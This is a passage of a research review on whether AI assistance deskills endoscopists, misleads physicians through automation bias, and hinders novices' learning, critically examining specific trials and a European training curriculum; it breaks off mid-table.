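Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese center from January 2021 to December 2023. The center put detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms, so its doctors did both assisted and unassisted procedures throughout. From 5,717 eligible patients, the researchers formed two groups of 2,356 by propensity score matching, which pairs patients who were equally likely to be in a room with the software, judging by their recorded characteristics.

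The researchers tracked performance by cumulative summation, or CUSUM, which keeps a running score across successive patients. In its simplest form, the score after *n* patients is

$$S_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - p_0)$$

where *x* is 1 if the doctor finds an adenoma in patient *i* and 0 if not, and *p*₀ is a reference rate. With a reference rate of 25%, each patient in whom the doctor finds an adenoma adds 0.75 and each of the others subtracts 0.25. A doctor who detects adenomas in exactly a quarter of patients stays near zero, while one who detects them in 30% climbs by about 5 for every 100 patients. A loss of skill would appear as a climb that flattens or turns downward, so the method can show when performance changed as well as whether it did. It needs long series to be reliable, since chance alone typically moves the score by 4 or 5 over 100 patients.

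Okumura and colleagues divided the doctors by their detection rates before the software was introduced. High detectors had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients and low detectors in fewer. Both groups improved in assisted procedures. In unassisted procedures, the high detectors' scores rose faster over time, while the low detectors showed no significant change.

The high detectors' result is somewhat stronger than it looks, because some of them will have qualified by luck, and regression to the mean should have lowered their later rates. The same effect should have raised the low detectors' rates, so the lack of change in those rates could hide a small loss. Like the Polish study, this one had no comparison group of doctors without the software.

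The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) called the study the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. It also cautioned that the study covered one center, included no beginners and had developers of the software on the research team. The editorial wrongly described the fall in the Polish study as greatest among less experienced doctors, when all 19 doctors in that study were experienced.

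Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, also noticed that doctors in the Japanese data found significantly fewer large adenomas and fewer invasive cancers when the software was on. Henry and East suggest that the software draws doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. If they are right, the examination could become less valuable even if a doctor's detection rate held steady.

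The Japanese team's answer, *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), reports invasive cancers in 0.7% of patients with the software and 1.8% without it, and high-grade adenomas in 3.0% and 4.6%. The team argues that these growths were too large for anyone to need help seeing them (the cancers averaged 20.6 mm), so the difference more likely came from unrecorded differences between the patients. This is plausible, but it also means that the matching left the two groups unequal in a way that matters. The figures also need clarification, because the reply lists 79 high-grade adenomas and 31 cancers in the unassisted group, whereas the stated percentages of 2,356 patients would be about 108 and 42.

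### Norway: before, during and after

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three clinics in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked first without the AI software, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 procedures in each phase. Seven doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study and made up the inexperienced group. The other six had done more than 1,000.

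The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Norway's national quality registry uses this figure as a stand-in for the adenoma detection rate because it does not require a laboratory result. However, doctors estimate polyp size by eye, comparing the polyp with an instrument of known dimensions, and they vary considerably in how they do this.

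| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% of 678 | 39.5% of 651 | 36.3% of 476 |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% of 1,075 | 26.7% of 1,088 | 27.2% of 1,045 |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it and made no significant difference to the experienced ones. The inexperienced doctors probably kept almost none of their gain after losing the software, although the figures in the table suggest they kept more than half. Three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 procedures in the last phase, and all three had started with below-average rates, so the doctors who found more polyps did a larger share of the procedures. If each of the seven had kept the same rate as in the first phase, the group would still have ended at about 35.8%.

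Pedersen and colleagues compared the odds of finding a polyp in the first and last phases, using a statistical model that accounts for which doctor did each procedure. The odds ratio, where 1 means no change, was 1.03 for the inexperienced doctors (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34) and 0.93 for the experienced ones (0.76 to 1.12). The lower limits correspond to a fall from 31.9% to about 27% in the first group and from 28.3% to about 23% in the second. The study therefore found no loss of skill, but its results are also consistent with a loss of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish estimate.

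Changes in the patients could be hiding a loss of skill among the inexperienced doctors. In the last phase, their patients were older (a median of 61 years against 56), and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease (15.1% against 25.8%), a condition in which these doctors found fewer polyps. Both changes should raise detection. The odds ratio of 1.03 is not adjusted for either, because Pedersen and colleagues included a variable in their adjusted model only if it showed some sign of an effect on its own, and the change of phase did not.

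Every doctor also went through the phases in the same order, so the effect of the software is mixed up with the passage of time. For the inexperienced group, the last phase came on average 17 months after the first. Inexperienced doctors might be expected to improve over that time, so a flat result could conceal never-skilling. Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after the first 300 colonoscopies, so this is less of a worry for doctors who had already done that many.

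They conclude that the results are evidence against the idea that exposure erodes skill, at least for inexperienced doctors, but they have the least evidence about that group. The results for individual doctors are not much help either. Among the experienced doctors, three did worse at the end than at the start and three did better, which could reflect chance with no change in skill or a mixture of real gains and losses.

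### What could reconcile the results

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days when researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The harm might therefore be temporary, with doctors becoming less attentive while they expect help to return and perhaps recovering once it is gone for good. But the Japanese doctors also alternated, for three years, and did not decline, so this explanation can fit all three studies only if the inattention also wears off with long use. Following the Polish doctors beyond March 2022 would test whether it does.

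If skill decayed through lack of practice, the doctors who had used the software longest should have lost the most. But the fall appeared in Poland, where exposure was shorter. The analysis there covers 734 assisted procedures, or about 40 per doctor, not counting the early ones that the researchers left out. Doctors with decades of experience seem unlikely to have forgotten how to spot a polyp so quickly, especially while they were still doing nearly half of their procedures unassisted. If the Polish fall is real, a change in attention or effort is a better explanation than decay.

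The outcomes also differ, since the Polish rate includes adenomas of any size while the Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 mm. If less attentive doctors mainly miss the smallest growths, detection would fall in Poland and hold steady in Norway. The unchanged number of advanced adenomas in Poland fits this explanation, which would make the loss less serious for patients.

The differences may also come from patient mix or chance rather than from the doctors. The suspension of screening changed who came for a colonoscopy in Poland, and the Norwegian clinics saw a different mix of patients in each phase. Chance could account for much of the rest. A true fall of 3 or 4 points fits within both the Polish and the Norwegian confidence intervals, so the two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. The Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the other two, because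 its endoscopists with high detection rates improved, while detection fell most at the Polish centers with the highest rates.

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which doctors would switch between working with and without the software in a random order. This design would deal with the fixed order in the Norwegian study and the change of patients in the Polish one. The trials would still need some doctors who never use the software, since earlier exposure could affect the others' unassisted results.

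### Telling polyps apart by eye

After finding a polyp, a doctor can judge from its appearance whether it is an adenoma or something harmless. This is called optical diagnosis, and other software assists with it by proposing a classification. Optical diagnosis involves more judgment than spotting a polyp, and it offers better conditions for learning because the laboratory later gives the doctor a definite answer.

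Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues (2026), in *Upskilling of optical diagnosis performance over time with computer assisted diagnosis use*, analyzed 2,855 polyps that 30 doctors in Montreal classified between January 2021 and July 2025. When doctors used the diagnosis software, their odds of classifying a polyp correctly rose by 3.4% a month. Without it, the odds rose by 1.1% a month, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.3% to 2.5%).

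Oleksiw and colleagues take the faster rise as support for upskilling, but they found no significant gain in unassisted performance. The doctors may only have become better at using the software. Twelve of the 30 never used it, so the unassisted figures also mix doctors who could have learned from it with doctors who could not. Comparing those two groups on unassisted cases would test upskilling more directly, but the conference abstract does not report that comparison.

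### The European curriculum

Endoscopists' professional bodies have had to give advice before the research was settled. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published its training curriculum, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025), in December 2025. Yuichi Mori, who led the work, also co-authored the Polish and Norwegian studies.

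The society used a Delphi process, which measures agreement among experts through anonymous votes, usually over several rounds with revisions in between. It invited all its members to apply and chose a taskforce of 25, who settled on four clinical questions and searched the literature on each. They found too few prospective studies to grade the evidence in the standard way, so they drafted six "good practice statements" from expert opinion. In February 2025, the taskforce, three advisers in computer engineering and a wider panel of voting members rated each statement on a five-point scale. A statement passed if at least 80% agreed. All six passed in the first round, so the society did not hold a second round.

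| Stage | Statement, in brief | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | Have basic competence in standard endoscopy | 93% |
| Before adoption | Understand basic AI concepts | 90% |
| Before adoption | Provide AI literacy programs with hands-on practice | 99% |
| Training | Know the biases that affect work with AI | 93% |
| Training | Learn not to rely exclusively on AI | 97% |
| Independent use | Monitor performance before, during and after introduction | 92% |

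Agreement was this high partly because the statements require so little. Few endoscopists would vote against basic competence or for relying exclusively on a machine. The votes do not show that following the curriculum would protect anyone's skill.

Mori and colleagues support the requirement that trainees become competent before using AI by citing studies in which AI helped trainees who already had basic skills. They concede that these studies only imply the requirement and that no evidence directly supports it. A study that did so would have to compare such trainees with others who started using AI earlier. On AI literacy, they say that nobody has defined how much technical knowledge an endoscopist needs and that practical experience with a particular tool may matter more than theory.

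The training stage covers automation bias, anchoring and two tendencies that lead doctors to ignore good advice. These are algorithm aversion, in which people stop trusting software after seeing it make a mistake, and conservatism bias, in which people hold on to what they already believe. The definitions come mostly from psychology and from research on other kinds of automation. Mori and colleagues propose remedies such as fewer false alarms, clearer explanations and more time to decide, although they acknowledge that endoscopy depends on quick decisions. They knew of no study that had tested whether training improves how people work with AI, in endoscopy or elsewhere.

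The curriculum draws most directly on the colonoscopy studies in its discussion of monitoring. It cites the Polish result and the eye-tracking experiment as reasons to track detection rates, and raises the possibility of withdrawing the software if performance suffers. It also suggests that a period without the software might be needed to see how using it affects doctors' own ability.

Monitoring individual doctors is harder than the curriculum implies. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22% in one doctor, a hospital would need roughly 800 of that doctor's unassisted procedures from before introducing the software and another 800 from after. No doctor in the Norwegian study did more than 325 in a single phase. A hospital could realistically monitor a whole department for a decline, but the department's average can stay level while some of its doctors get worse.

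### When trainees should first meet AI

The curriculum is least settled on when trainees should start using AI, the question that matters most for their training. Its first statement is that clinicians who use AI need basic competence, which seems to mean that trainees should learn without it. But Mori and colleagues later write that the evidence is too limited to recommend either introducing AI at the very start of training or waiting until after the basic skills.

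Lei, Marlicz and colleagues (2026) take up this point in a letter to the journal, *Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training*. They write that early use might reinforce careful inspection habits but might also lead to dependence, mental overload and automation bias. They lean against withholding AI from trainees, and cite as a precedent the scope guide, which gives trainees extra visual information about the instrument. They say trainees learn to combine this information with what they see and feel, and can adapt when the guide is missing. They would rather have the curriculum define specific abilities, such as how to respond when the software is uncertain, and use simulations in which the trainee and the software disagree.

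A little evidence favors early use. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared endoscopists' later independent work and reported better quality measures for those who had trained with AI than for those who had trained conventionally. But the study included only six endoscopists, so ordinary differences in talent could have produced the result.

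Mori, Kopylov and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Lei et al*, agreed that the timing needs research and said that future revisions should give more guidance. They also warned against letting fears of deskilling dominate. They wrote that calculators may have weakened people's arithmetic but most people think the trade was worthwhile, and that medicine should concentrate on protecting life-critical skills such as resuscitation. The comparison works best for a tool that is always available and almost never wrong. Detection software is not yet that accurate, and it can flag something only in the parts of the bowel that a doctor brings into view.

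In their letter on the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov ask for more than is in the curriculum, even though Kopylov led the group that drafted its first three statements. They want regular sessions in which trainees work without the software, structured tests of competence, and separate teaching on the growths that are hardest to see. Pedersen and colleagues, by contrast, recommend giving the software first to trainees and early-career doctors, because those doctors gain the most from it.

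Both recommendations could be right, since one concerns today's patients and the other concerns the trainee's later skill. A training program could combine them by giving trainees the software for most patients and testing them regularly without it. The Norwegian study does not show how that would work for beginners, because even its least experienced participants had already done at least 100 colonoscopies.

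## Physicians: whether training in AI prevents deference to wrong advice

The European endoscopy curriculum asks doctors to learn how AI works and where it fails, on the assumption that this knowledge will help them reject bad advice. A team in Pakistan tested this assumption by giving physicians trained in AI advice from ChatGPT that was sometimes wrong and seeing whether they followed it.

### A trial with deliberate errors

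For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The course covered what large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with access to conventional reference sources and to ChatGPT's recommendations, which they could consult or ignore. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

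Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from, judging the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| Outcome | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

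These averages include the three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If the errors in the advice caused the whole drop, the reasoning score on the other three cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

The comparison group also had ChatGPT, so the 14 points are how much worse physicians did with some bad advice than with all good advice. Part of that gap is help that the group given some bad advice missed. The notice for a talk by Qazi (2026), *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, describes the comparison group as "unassisted physicians", which makes the finding sound more alarming than it is. The study would have needed a third group working without AI to show that flawed advice leaves physicians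 worse off than no advice.

### Whether the course helped

An earlier trial by the same team did include such a group. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians completed the study after training in AI. Those with access to a language model averaged 71.4% on their cases, compared with 42.6% for those with conventional resources alone. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points.

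Both groups had received AI literacy training, so the trial doesn't support the claim in Qazi's talk notice that the training produced this gain. The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, and the trial shows that access helped trained physicians. It doesn't show whether untrained physicians would have gained as much.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues that gives the training some indirect support. Fifty American physicians worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4, and access made no measurable difference (median scores of 76% with it and 74% without). Training may explain why the Pakistani physicians benefited and the Americans did not. But the trials also differed in their cases and physicians, and the Pakistani physicians had much more room to improve, since their colleagues without the model scored 42.6%, against 74% in the American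 trial.

Both trials also found that physicians made too little use of good advice. In the American trial, GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In the Pakistani trial, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians using it, despite their training. A course that mainly warned about errors could widen this gap by making doctors more suspicious of advice that is usually right.

Researchers would have to randomize the training as well as the errors to learn how the course affects deference. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial with deliberate errors had no untrained physicians, so it shows that trained physicians were still misled but can't show that training is ineffective. The trained physicians lost 14 points. If untrained physicians would have lost 25, the course prevented almost half of the damage; if 14, it did nothing; and if 8, it made matters worse.

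The last possibility is plausible, because a course can increase trust as well as caution. *Medical Student Experiences With ChatGPT* describes a pilot survey at the University of Florida in which students who had encountered AI in medical school were more likely both to cross-check a chatbot's answers and to trust AI with clinical decisions. The survey cannot show whether the exposure or the attitude came first.

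### Clinical experience as protection

If a course in AI does not reliably protect doctors, long experience of the clinical task might. Dratsch and colleagues tested this in a 2023 experiment, *Automation bias in mammography*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, after seeing a rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The researchers had in fact made up the ratings. The first ten were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that readers rated correctly:

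| Readers | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced readers were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got over half of the mammograms wrong. The experiment shows that radiologists can be swayed by wrong suggestions, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens in a clinic, where systems are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40 and a mistake has consequences for a patient. The high error rate does not necessarily exaggerate the problem, though, because a reader who rarely meets an error has less reason to look for one.

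Results from two later studies differ on how much experience helps. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025), 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students diagnosed each of 21 eardrum photographs unaided and then again with invented AI probabilities. These probabilities pointed to the wrong diagnosis for three of the photographs. On those three, accuracy fell by a similar amount in both groups, from 35% to 17% among students and from 56% to 36% among doctors with at least 11 years of experience.

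In Hedman and colleagues' data, participants who were right at first and then saw wrong advice ended up wrong in 174 of 322 decisions (54%). Those who were wrong at first and then saw correct advice ended up right in 784 of 1,530 (51%). When the advice contradicted their first answer, they followed it about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so they were hardly distinguishing good advice from bad. Their overall accuracy still rose from 64% to 75%, because the advice was correct for 18 of the 21 photographs.

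In Ankara, by contrast, wrong AI advice barely reduced senior trainees' accuracy. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of breast images with an AI estimate of cancer risk. The ten early-stage residents chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sound and in 45.3% when it was wrong. The ten advanced residents, who had all completed a breast imaging rotation, chose correctly in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases, respectively.

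That is the most encouraging result here, and it came from residents with more training in breast imaging. But ChatGPT wrote the cases as text, with the findings already described, so nobody had to interpret an image. The wrong estimates were also off by 33 to 80 percentage points, so someone who already knew the answer could easily spot the error. The experienced Swedish doctors often didn't know the answer, since without advice they got only 56% of the misleading photographs right. Clinical skill seems to protect doctors when it is enough to settle the case, but much less when they are unsure, which is when they are most likely to want advice.

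In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumor cells in a sample was above or below 25%. In about 7% of 560 assessments, they dropped a correct judgment after seeing wrong advice. This figure cannot be compared with the Swedish 54%, because the 560 include assessments in which the advice was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. Experts switched sides to match the advice 67 times, 29 times from wrong to right and 38 times from right to wrong, so following the AI did more harm than good on this threshold. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, although it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

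Doctors can also be misled when an AI fails to flag a problem. Having learned to question the AI's suggestions doesn't help them in these cases, because there is no suggestion to question. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2026 eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues of ten British breast-screening readers. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The study was small and used a test set with an unusually high number of errors.

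### Why knowing about errors was not enough

The physicians in the Pakistani trial had been taught to evaluate a model's output critically. But knowing that language models make mistakes gave them equal reason to doubt the recommendations in all six cases, so it did not help them identify the three to reject. A doctor who knows that a tool is wrong one time in ten has to check each answer or accept some errors.

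When software draws a box around a possible polyp, the doctor can check it by looking inside the box, but a proposed diagnosis is harder to check. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently, so doctors who could not have solved the case alone would also struggle to notice wrong advice. Neither of the language-model trials tested this explanation, but it fits the better performance of the senior residents in Ankara.

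A natural response is to tell doctors to check the sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, using their system CORA, which answers dermatology questions and shows the passages it drew on from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then read CORA's answer, judged whether each source supported it, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

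In 48 decisions, the physician's own answer had been right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they judged that no source supported CORA's, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did. Reading the sources protected them well only against errors that lacked apparent support.

The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive sources at random. Physicians who were already wavering may have read the sources more generously. If so, their change of mind partly explains the apparent support. Even so, these physicians did what a literacy course would teach and still gave up 15 correct answers, relying on a source that seemed to support a wrong one.

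Deference to wrong advice may not be specific to AI. In a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that their accuracy suffered to a similar extent in both cases. If doctors defer to any confident adviser when they are uncertain, teaching them about the weaknesses of language models addresses only part of the cause.

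Qazi's team has since tried warning physicians about individual cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a colored traffic light, both based on the average rating from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

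This fits the idea that trained physicians lacked a sign of which advice to doubt. But the trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from the effect of the general accuracy figure, and it measured scores while the cues were on the screen. Some physicians may have just deferred to the traffic light, which would mislead them whenever all the models made the same mistake.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from test cases, but *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot in real clinics. A statistical classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying. It is weaker evidence about whether physicians followed wrong advice, because notes can look alike on average even if a few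 physicians followed a few serious errors.

### Questioning a trainee about AI

In *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025), a review article in the New England Journal of Medicine, Raja-Elie Abdulnour, Brian Gin and Christy Boscardin make a supervisor responsible for checking. Their framework, DEFT-AI, structures the supervisor's conversation with a trainee who has used AI on a case. The letters stand for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation for AI use.

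In a hypothetical case, a resident sees a woman with a cough, a slight fever and a sharp pain on one side of her chest. An X-ray shows a small shadow. The resident describes all this to a chatbot but does not mention that the patient had a knee replacement two weeks ago. The chatbot proposes pneumonia, and the resident prepares to start antibiotics. The patient in fact has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung.

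The supervisor first asks the resident what she thinks the diagnosis is, what else she considered and how she used the chatbot. She says she consulted it before listing any possible diagnoses of her own, and shows him what she typed.

The supervisor then asks for the evidence. The cough, fever and shadow fit a clot as well as pneumonia, but the recent surgery and a heart rate of 112 make a clot more likely. Doctors often use a checklist called the Wells score, which gives 1.5 points each for recent surgery and a heart rate above 100. A total above 4 usually leads straight to a scan. But the checklist also gives 3 points if the doctor considers a clot at least as likely as any other diagnosis. A resident who has accepted pneumonia will score this patient at 3, while one who has kept an open mind may score her at 6. The chatbot's suggestion has therefore influenced the score, which looks like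 an independent check on it. The supervisor also asks the resident for evidence that the chatbot is reliable for questions like this one.

In the feedback step, the resident first assesses her own work. The supervisor agrees that she took a careful history but points out that she stopped using it once she had a plausible answer. He also teaches her two general lessons, that clots can imitate infections and that a chatbot can only use the information in the prompt.

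Finally, the supervisor recommends "centaur" use of AI for patients like this. Abdulnour and colleagues define this as dividing the work so that the person keeps some tasks for herself, in contrast to "cyborg" use, in which person and AI work closely together throughout. Next time, the resident should write down her own possible diagnoses before asking the chatbot what she has missed.

The conversation deals with the particular error, which a general course could not do. It works because the supervisor knows enough about blood clots to doubt pneumonia, and because the resident admits to using the chatbot. A supervisor who was as unsure as the resident, or who had consulted the same chatbot, might go through all five steps and still approve the antibiotics. El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026) write in *Deskilling dilemma* that trainees often understand the technology better than their supervisors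 do, and they want medical schools to train the teachers too.

### What educators propose and what researchers have tested

The bodies that oversee medical education have so far mostly offered general guidance. In 2025, the Association of American Medical Colleges, which represents US medical schools and co-sponsors the body that accredits them, published principles for the responsible use of AI. The association asks schools to keep medical education centered on people, to train staff as well as students, and to monitor and evaluate the tools they adopt. Schools do not have to follow the principles to keep their accreditation.

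El Tarhouny and Farghaly propose regular practice sessions without digital aids, exercises in which trainees explain how an aid influenced their thinking, and assessments that examine how trainees reached an answer as well as whether it was right. They present these proposals as opinion. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends similar habits, such as listing possible diagnoses before consulting the system, but says that nobody has evaluated their effect on diagnostic performance. Abdulnour and colleagues do not report a trial of DEFT-AI either.

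Studies of AI training have often measured outcomes other than resistance to wrong advice. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* discusses a study by Xin and colleagues that followed 372 senior medical students through a year of clinical training with AI tools. The study measured AI literacy and critical thinking by questionnaire, so its results depend on how well students judge themselves. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a more relevant pilot, in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on AI's limitations and then worked on a diagnostic exercise with a chatbot. It notes that evaluations of automation bias at this stage of training remain limited.

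Doctors already worry about the problem. *Artificial Intelligence-Related Risks in Interventional Pulmonology* cites a survey of lung specialists in which 81% considered "automation bias" relevant to their work after reading a definition, though only 38% had known the term. A course could easily teach the term, but the trials with deliberate errors suggest that this would not be enough. Those trials also offer a better way to test training than a questionnaire. A medical school could randomly assign half of a class to any of these exercises, give everyone practice cases with some wrong advice, and count how often each group abandons a correct answer. It would also need to count how often each group rejects good advice, because a student who ignored the AI altogether would get a perfect score on the first measure.

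## Novices: what people learn when an assistant supplies the answer

The physicians in the Pakistani trial already knew how to diagnose patients when they were given a chatbot. Beginners have less skill to fall back on, and the danger for them is never-skilling, which means failing to learn the skill in the first place. In studies of school students, software engineers and people recruited online, those who had used an assistant did worse once it was taken away than those who had never had it. A study of customer-support workers suggests the opposite.

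### School mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a randomized experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practiced math problems with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version designed as a tutor, and some with only their usual course materials. All then took an exam without assistance.

During practice, students with the open chatbot scored 48% higher than students without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the open-chatbot group scored 17% lower than students who had practiced without AI. These percentages are relative, so if those students had averaged 60 out of 100, the open-chatbot group would have averaged about 50.

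Both versions used GPT-4 but had different instructions. The researchers' instructions for the tutor included the correct solution to each problem, teachers' advice on common mistakes, and a direction to offer hints without giving away the answer. Students using the tutor therefore still had to do the work, whereas those using the open chatbot could ask for the answer and copy it. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a Stanford University summary of the trial, describes the open chatbot group as using GPT-4 as a "crutch".

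The tutor's safeguards removed most of the harm, but they did not lead to better exam results, even though practice scores had more than doubled. A teacher who judged the tutor by those practice scores would have greatly overestimated it. The trial also leaves some doubt about why the tutor was safer. The tutor withheld answers, but it also had the correct solutions, while the open chatbot could make mistakes, so the comparison cannot separate the harm of copying from the harm of learning something wrong.

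Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that the students who used AI, including the high achievers, were too optimistic about how much they had learned. Gillen's pilots had also overestimated how well they flew.

### Giving up sooner

People may also do worse after losing an assistant because they stop trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in three randomized experiments with 1,222 people recruited online in the United States. Participants worked on fractions or reading questions, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so a participant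 who skipped a problem had chosen not to try.

| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the top row is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, a test that people with AI could pass without knowing how to do fractions. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, so more of the weakest participants stayed in the AI group. In the improved version, the researchers screened people on problems they had solved before getting any help. The gap shrank to 6 points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

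These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and most participants will have learned fractions years earlier, so the results are better evidence of a drop in effort, or a missed chance to warm up, than of never-skilling. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make ordinary work feel slow, and that people who never struggle alone don't find out what they can do. Something similar might explain why detection fell so quickly among the Polish endoscopists. The researchers tested people only immediately after removing the AI, so nobody knows whether the effect in these experiments outlasts the session.

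In the improved fractions experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification and 77% for the group without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for hints may have done better than those who asked for answers because of the kind of people they were. The 37 who said they had not used the assistant at all solved 89%, 12 points more than the group without AI. Both groups had worked unaided, so that gap probably reflects differences between the people in them.

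### Engineers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial at the AI company Anthropic with 52 software engineers who had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. Each engineer had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could consult an AI assistant that was able to write the complete solution. The rest had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

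In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), engineers who had AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but it is large either way. The engineers with AI finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. All of them completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without AI ran out of time on the second.

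The gap was widest on debugging, or working out why code fails. The engineers without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for those with AI, and had to fix the errors themselves. Shen and Tamkin think much of the learning came from doing so. Debugging is also the skill a person needs to catch an assistant's mistakes, so the engineers with AI learned less of what they would need to supervise it.

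Shen and Tamkin recorded the engineers' screens because about a third of the no-AI group in an early pilot had used AI anyway. Liu and colleagues only asked people not to use AI, so their figures are less certain.

Anthropic describes the engineers as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They were new to Trio but experienced at programming, so the trial is limited evidence about people entering the profession. They also took the quiz minutes after finishing the tasks, so it is unclear how much either group would have remembered a month later.

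### Ways of using the assistant

From the recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of the engineers with AI into six patterns of use.

| What the engineer did | Engineers | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
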